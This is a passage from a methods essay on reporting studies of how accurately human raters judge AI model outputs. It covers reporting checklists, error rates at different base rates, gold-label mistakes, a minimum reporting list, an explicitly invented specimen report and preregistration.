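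In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19.

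Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so typical reports were probably worse. But the developers wrote them before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is becoming more detailed. The audit covers tests of models, and no comparable audit of studies of rater accuracy appears to exist.

One of their examples shows how an unexplained change in the test can mislead readers. On a set of virology questions, OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores might conclude that the newer model was no better. Error rates from two rater studies could mislead in the same way if one study let raters run the code and the other didn't.

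### Do checklists change what authors report?

The best evidence on whether reporting standards improve reporting comes from STARD, which first appeared in 2003 with 25 items. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, later evaluations found that studies reported 1.4 more items on average after its publication (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). This is about 6% of the list. Bossuyt and colleagues call the improvement modest and say that a substantial one requires more than a list of items.

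Even this small gain may not be entirely due to STARD, because stricter editors or better training could have improved reporting over the same years. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* also notes that reporting became more complete after STARD, but those other causes could partly explain that trend too.

The average could also understate how much the checklist helps authors who use it. If a fifth of authors used STARD and the rest changed nothing, an average gain of 1.4 items would mean a gain of 7 items for those who used it. Use may be low. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that only 5 cited STARD in their methods.

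Those 74 studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, or 66%. Nearly all reported the first seven items, such as the study's objectives and the eligibility criteria, so the average for the other 23 was only about 56%. An overall adherence score can look respectable even when many of the details readers need to judge bias are missing.

Scoring adherence to a reporting standard is itself a rating task. In the ultrasound study, kappa between the papers' scorers was only 0.54. Reed and colleagues found that applying STREAM "unavoidably required some subjective judgement", even with a detailed scoring guide. They had two people score most tests independently, settled disagreements as a group and invited the developers to object. A gain of one or two reported items between two periods could partly reflect a change in the scorers, just as a change in the FAR between checkpoints could reflect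 a change in the raters.

### Burden, box-ticking and flexibility

Checklists take time to complete, and extensions make them longer. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of AI checklists in healthcare, describes the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. But the developers of the standards say good reporting needn't take much work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* argues that medical reporting could improve substantially if authors, editors, reviewers and funders each made a relatively small effort.

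For studies of raters, this reply is right about some items but not others. Stating the time limit or how researchers counted unfinished judgements takes one sentence. Estimating how often the gold labels are wrong may take days of expert work, but authors who haven't done it can say so in one sentence, which still helps the reader.

Another objection is that authors may tick boxes without giving useful information. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Specific questions are harder to evade, but McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can fully meet STREAM even if its test is badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws. A checklist therefore helps only if reviewers or readers examine the answers.

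Authors don't always complete the checklist, either. In one STARD-AI checklist submitted with a medical preprint, the rows for intended sample size and for data and code availability are blank, so a reader can't tell whether the authors had nothing to report or overlooked the rows. The EQUATOR Network, which publishes reporting guidelines for health research, instructs authors using STARD to explain any item they leave out.

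That rule also partly addresses the concern that checklists force every study into the same form. Researchers whose study had no time limit can state that the item doesn't apply. Pittelkow and colleagues add that reporting guidelines prescribe what researchers should disclose about a study, not how they should design it. STREAM also lets developers who can't publish sensitive details of their raters or tasks show them to an independent third party, which then publicly vouches for the information.

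Standards can also become outdated. The review of AI checklists warns that AI may develop faster than STARD-AI, and the planned replacement for GRRAS comes 15 years after the original. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it. The items that matter most for rater error should stay useful longer than those about particular AI methods, because the base rate and the time limit affect raters regardless of which model produced the outputs.

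Checklists are most useful before a study begins. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* notes that agreement studies are often part of a larger project, whose practical constraints can prevent researchers from collecting enough data. It recommends settling questions about the raters and the statistical analysis before collecting data. The same applies to studies of rater accuracy. If researchers don't record which rater gave each verdict and in what order, they can't recover this information later.

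## What must a study report for its error rates to be comparable?

Two studies can both follow a reporting standard and still publish figures that mislead a reader who compares them. Suppose study X reports a rater accuracy of 85% and study Y reports 90%. Y's raters look better. But half of the outputs in X were wrong, compared with 10% in Y, and Y's raters approved nearly three times as large a share of the wrong ones:

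| | Base rate | FAR | FRR | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if 10% of outputs are wrong | Accuracy if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study X | 50% | 20% | 10% | 85% | 89% | 85% |
| Study Y | 10% | 55% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The last two columns show each study's accuracy at a common base rate b:

accuracy = 100% − b × FAR − (1 − b) × FRR

If 10% of outputs are wrong, the two groups are almost equally accurate. If half are wrong, X's raters are 15 points more accurate. X's raters are more accurate only when more than 12.5% of outputs are wrong. A reader who wants to know how often raters miss errors should therefore compare the FARs, even after recalculating the accuracies.

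The recalculation needs both error rates. If X had reported only its accuracy and base rate, a reader would know that the FAR and FRR add up to 30% but not the value of either. X's accuracy at a base rate of 10% could then be anything from 73%, if all the errors were false rejections, to 97%, if all were false approvals.

It can also make a precise figure imprecise. If Y had 500 outputs, only 50 of them were wrong, so its FAR has a 95% interval of about ±14 points even with independent verdicts. The resulting interval for Y's accuracy is about ±2 points at a base rate of 10%, but ±7 points at a base rate of 50%.

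### When the recalculation fails

The formula assumes that raters would keep the same FAR and FRR at the new base rate, but the prevalence effect suggests that they might not. X's raters have a d′ of 2.12 and a criterion of +0.22, while Y's have a d′ of 1.52 and a criterion of +0.89. If X's raters had seen as few errors as Y's raters and adopted their criterion, X's FAR would have been 43% and its FRR 3%. Accuracy would have been 93%, not the recalculated 89%, and the gap between the two FARs would have been 12 percentage points instead of 35.

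Raters in two studies with the same base rate may still use different criteria. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, changing the feedback items shifted both error rates.

The recalculation also assumes that errors are equally hard to spot in both studies. The raters from the first section miss 10% of blatant errors and 60% of subtle ones. They would have X's FAR of 20% if a fifth of the wrong outputs contained subtle errors, and Y's FAR of 55% if nine tenths did. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a similar effect in medicine, where a change of population in one simulation altered the shares of ill people caught and healthy people cleared by as much as 30%.

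Finally, mistaken gold labels distort the two FARs by different amounts. Suppose the gold labels in both studies mark 2% of correct outputs as incorrect. X's true FAR would then be about 19% instead of the published 20%, and Y's would be about 46% instead of 55%.

The recalculation is most reliable when the new base rate is close to the original one, the outputs come from similar models and tasks, and someone has checked the gold labels. Otherwise, a range is better. For X at a base rate of 10%, that range would include both 89% and 93%.

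### A minimum list

The following list is a synthesis of the problems described in earlier sections, not an established standard. Without the first group of items, a reader can't tell whether two error rates measure the same thing, or can't put them on the same scale:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Target quantity: which raters, which outputs and what conditions, including the time allowed | Two correct figures can differ because they answer different questions |
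| Counts of approvals and rejections for correct and incorrect outputs, for each checkpoint | Accuracy or the gap alone can't be converted to another base rate |
| Base rate, how the researchers set it and what raters knew about it | Raters who expect few errors may miss more of them |
| Each output's chance of selection | Readers need it to reweight a sample with extra hard cases |
| Source of the gold labels and their accuracy in a check | A few mistaken labels can double the FAR when errors are rare |
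| Instructions, response scale and treatment of "unsure" and unfinished verdicts | A different scoring rule changes the FAR without any change in the raters |
| Verdicts per output and the rule for combining them | A panel's error rate is not an individual's |
| Intervals that allow for variation among both raters and outputs | Otherwise a chance difference can look like a real one |

The second group helps to explain a difference once a reader has found one:

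| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Numbers of raters hired, screened out and lost | The remaining raters may be better or worse than the original pool |
| Time used per output | Raters who often reach the limit might catch more errors with longer |
| Order, blinding and feedback | Practice, fatigue or expectations can look like a change in the model |
| Pay | Bonuses can encourage guessing, speed or leniency |
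| Length of the outputs | Longer outputs take longer to check |
| Individual verdicts, with codes for raters and outputs | Readers can redo the analysis under other rules |

The division is a matter of judgement. The order of judging belongs in the first group if the study compares checkpoints, because checkpoints A and B can't be compared if raters judged all of A before any of B. Individual verdicts can also make up for weaknesses elsewhere, because a reader who has them, along with the gold labels and selection probabilities, can calculate the counts, combine votes differently and work out new intervals.

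Scoring rules can affect an error rate as much as the raters do. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, accuracy was more than 5 points higher when the same verdicts were scored by majority vote than when they were scored individually. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer and a tied vote as "inaccurate", and analysed only the first 28 sentences each person rated. They also warn against directly comparing the majority's accuracy in their first and last rounds, because sentences averaged 5.5 verdicts in one and 3.61 in the other. These choices are defensible, but another team could reasonably have made different ones.

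*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows why the chances of selection matter. Eight people checked an AI judge's decisions on whether predicted research ideas matched later papers. They labelled 340 idea-paper pairs, including pairs that the judge had not matched, and the analysis weighted the pairs by their chances of selection. People confirmed 45.6% of the judge's matches. After weighting, the judge was estimated to have found only 4.3% of the matches that people would have found among the candidate pairs (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Estimating this second figure required labels for pairs that the judge had not matched.

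That interval comes from resampling the pairs but not the human raters, so it probably understates the uncertainty. Kappa among the human raters was only 0.135 on the 30 pairs with more than one rater. The human raters also received brief instructions, while the judge had detailed scoring levels with examples, so some disagreements may reflect different instructions rather than mistakes.

Two recent audits suggest that researchers often leave out items on the list. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by language models. The median paper reported 7 of 20 details that matter for repeating the evaluation. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Most papers gave the number of outputs (85%) and of raters (77%), but only 29% gave information about payment and 9% reported statistical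 measures such as confidence intervals.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers described how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but gave information about rater training for only 18.7%. Studies that evaluated models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. Reporting rates across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract. Both audits mostly cover work that uses people's ratings as the standard, so they offer little evidence on how often researchers report a base rate or check gold labels.

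### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented comparison of two checkpoints of a programming model, A and B.

> The researchers estimated the share of each checkpoint's incorrect programs that computer science graduates approve when they have ten minutes and can run the code. The estimate covers a named public collection of 5,000 problems, from which the researchers drew 400 at random, giving each an 8% chance of selection. They took one program per problem from each checkpoint and kept the natural share of wrong programs. A program's gold label is "correct" if it passes every test for its problem. Two programmers, who did not see the raters' verdicts, rechecked 40 random "incorrect" labels per checkpoint and found one mistake for A and two for B. Forty raters each judged ten programs from A and ten from B in random order, and each program received one verdict. No rater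 saw the same problem twice. Raters could answer "approve", "reject" or "unsure". They did not know the share of wrong programs or which checkpoint had written each one, and they received no feedback. They earned $25 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. Of 52 people hired, eight failed a qualifying test and four left partway. The results exclude those four, and other raters judged their programs.

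| | A, incorrect | A, correct | B, incorrect | B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60 | 180 | 64 | 216 |
| Reject | 126 | 14 | 88 | 17 |
| Unsure or unfinished | 14 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 160 | 240 |

> With "unsure" and unfinished verdicts counted as rejections, the FAR rose from 30% to 40% (95% interval for the change −1 to +21 points). The FRR was 10% at both checkpoints (interval for the change −6 to +6 points). Both intervals come from resampling raters and programs. The median program grew from 42 to 61 lines, and the median rating time from 6.5 to 8.1 minutes. Raters spent more than nine minutes on 9% of A's programs and 21% of B's. The researchers registered their analysis plan before rating began. A public file contains every verdict, with codes for raters and programs.

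The gap is +10 points at both checkpoints, so reporting only the gap would have hidden the possible rise in the FAR. With the full counts, a reader can compare these results with a study that drops "unsure" and unfinished verdicts. When those verdicts are dropped here too, the FAR rises from 32% to 42%. The label checks suggest that mistaken gold labels account for about 1 point of the original 10-point rise, but this correction is rough because there were so few mistakes.

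The specimen also shows where the evidence is weak. The interval for the increase includes zero. B's programs were longer, and raters more often came close to the time limit on them, so haste may explain part of any increase. A follow-up with a 20-minute limit could test this.

Mei and colleagues also recommend a short passage of this kind and wrote one about their own audit. In it, they report 73% agreement between their coders on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section reports 81% and 0.51. The two sets of figures may describe different stages of the work, or one may be a mistake. Reporting individual verdicts would let readers resolve such discrepancies.

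### What laboratories may be unable to publish

Prompts from real users can contain personal information, and outputs from an unreleased model may be confidential. Jain and colleagues used real conversations with personal details removed, but the example they published was generated. In it, a user asks why some lakes are green. Such an example shows what the task looked like, but readers can't use it to check the gold labels or judge how subtle the real errors were.

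Publishing redacted versions of real items gives readers more information. In their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues accept redactions if the example still conveys how complex the task is. For full credit, developers must also state whether the example is representative. One of their sample texts places a redacted question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. A laboratory could similarly publish three redacted outputs, one approved by few of its raters, one by about half and one by nearly all, with the approval rate for each.

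A laboratory can publish counts of approvals and rejections by output length, subject and kind of error without releasing the prompts. Readers could then recalculate the FAR for another mix of errors, although very small groups would give unreliable rates and might reveal something about individual users.

Studies don't need to report raters' names, because random codes show which verdicts came from the same person. But codes don't guarantee anonymity if the file also lists each rater's age, nationality and employer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting requirements should not lead researchers to collect sensitive personal data they don't need. For a study of programming errors, it is usually enough to report the experience and qualifications of the group as a whole.

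If a laboratory can't release individual verdicts even with codes, it can publish two short lists instead, provided every rater judged every wrong output. One list gives the number of wrong outputs each rater approved, and the other gives the number of raters who approved each wrong output. Readers can use these lists and the FAR to estimate the variation between raters, the variation between outputs and the remaining variation, and then calculate an interval for new raters and new outputs. A comparison of checkpoints needs separate counts for each rater at each checkpoint, because raters may respond differently to the change. The lists are not enough if raters judged different outputs, because a rater may then have a high FAR only because their outputs were unusually difficult.

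When outputs are confidential, outsiders can't recheck the gold labels from any summary. An independent body could privately examine a random sample and publish the number of mistakes it found, much as McCaslin and colleagues propose for other sensitive details. Readers could then correct the FAR, which a statement that the body "reviewed the labels" wouldn't allow.

Laboratories could also compare their raters directly, without revealing their own prompts, by having them judge a shared public set of outputs with carefully checked gold labels. If one laboratory's raters had a FAR of 20% on this set and another's had 40% under the same conditions, the difference would have to come from the raters or from chance. However, the results might not hold for private outputs, and raters who had seen the public answers would look more accurate than they are.

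### What preregistration adds

Preregistration means recording a dated study plan before collecting the data. It limits researchers' freedom to choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. Researchers with three ways to treat "unsure", two rules for excluding raters and two ways to combine votes can calculate 12 versions of the FAR. If they ran a test on each version and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 46%. The real chance is lower because all the tests use the same verdicts, but it is still above 5%.

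When a study compares checkpoints, the plan should name them and state the main error rate, the scoring and exclusion rules, and how intervals will be calculated. It should also state which results would count against the researchers' expectation. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether they set the thresholds for such results before or after a test. In their sample text, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Researchers who expect training to mislead raters could likewise register that they will rule out a rise in the FAR of 5 percentage points or more if the whole interval for the change lies below 5 points.

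A plan must also set the sample size. Mei and colleagues found that none of the 284 papers had used a power calculation to choose it. The number of wrong outputs matters most for the FAR, but researchers may not know that number when they write the plan. They can register a target, such as 350 wrong outputs per checkpoint, and keep drawing outputs at random until the gold labels show that they have reached it. This doesn't bias the FAR, because the decision to stop depends only on the gold labels, not on the raters' verdicts.

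If a public plan would reveal an unreleased model, the laboratory could deposit the plan with an outside body and publish it with the results. The outside body would need to confirm the date of deposit, and the laboratory would need to commit to publishing the results whatever they were. Without that commitment, the laboratory could register several studies and release only the favourable ones.

Preregistration doesn't improve a poor design or make different designs comparable. One team could register that "unsure" counts as a rejection and another that it counts as half an approval, and both could follow their plans exactly. A reader would still need the number of "unsure" verdicts to compare their results. Researchers may also have good reason to depart from their plan, for example if they discover that a batch of gold labels is wrong. They should then report both the planned and the revised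 analysis, so readers can see how much the change affected the error rates.
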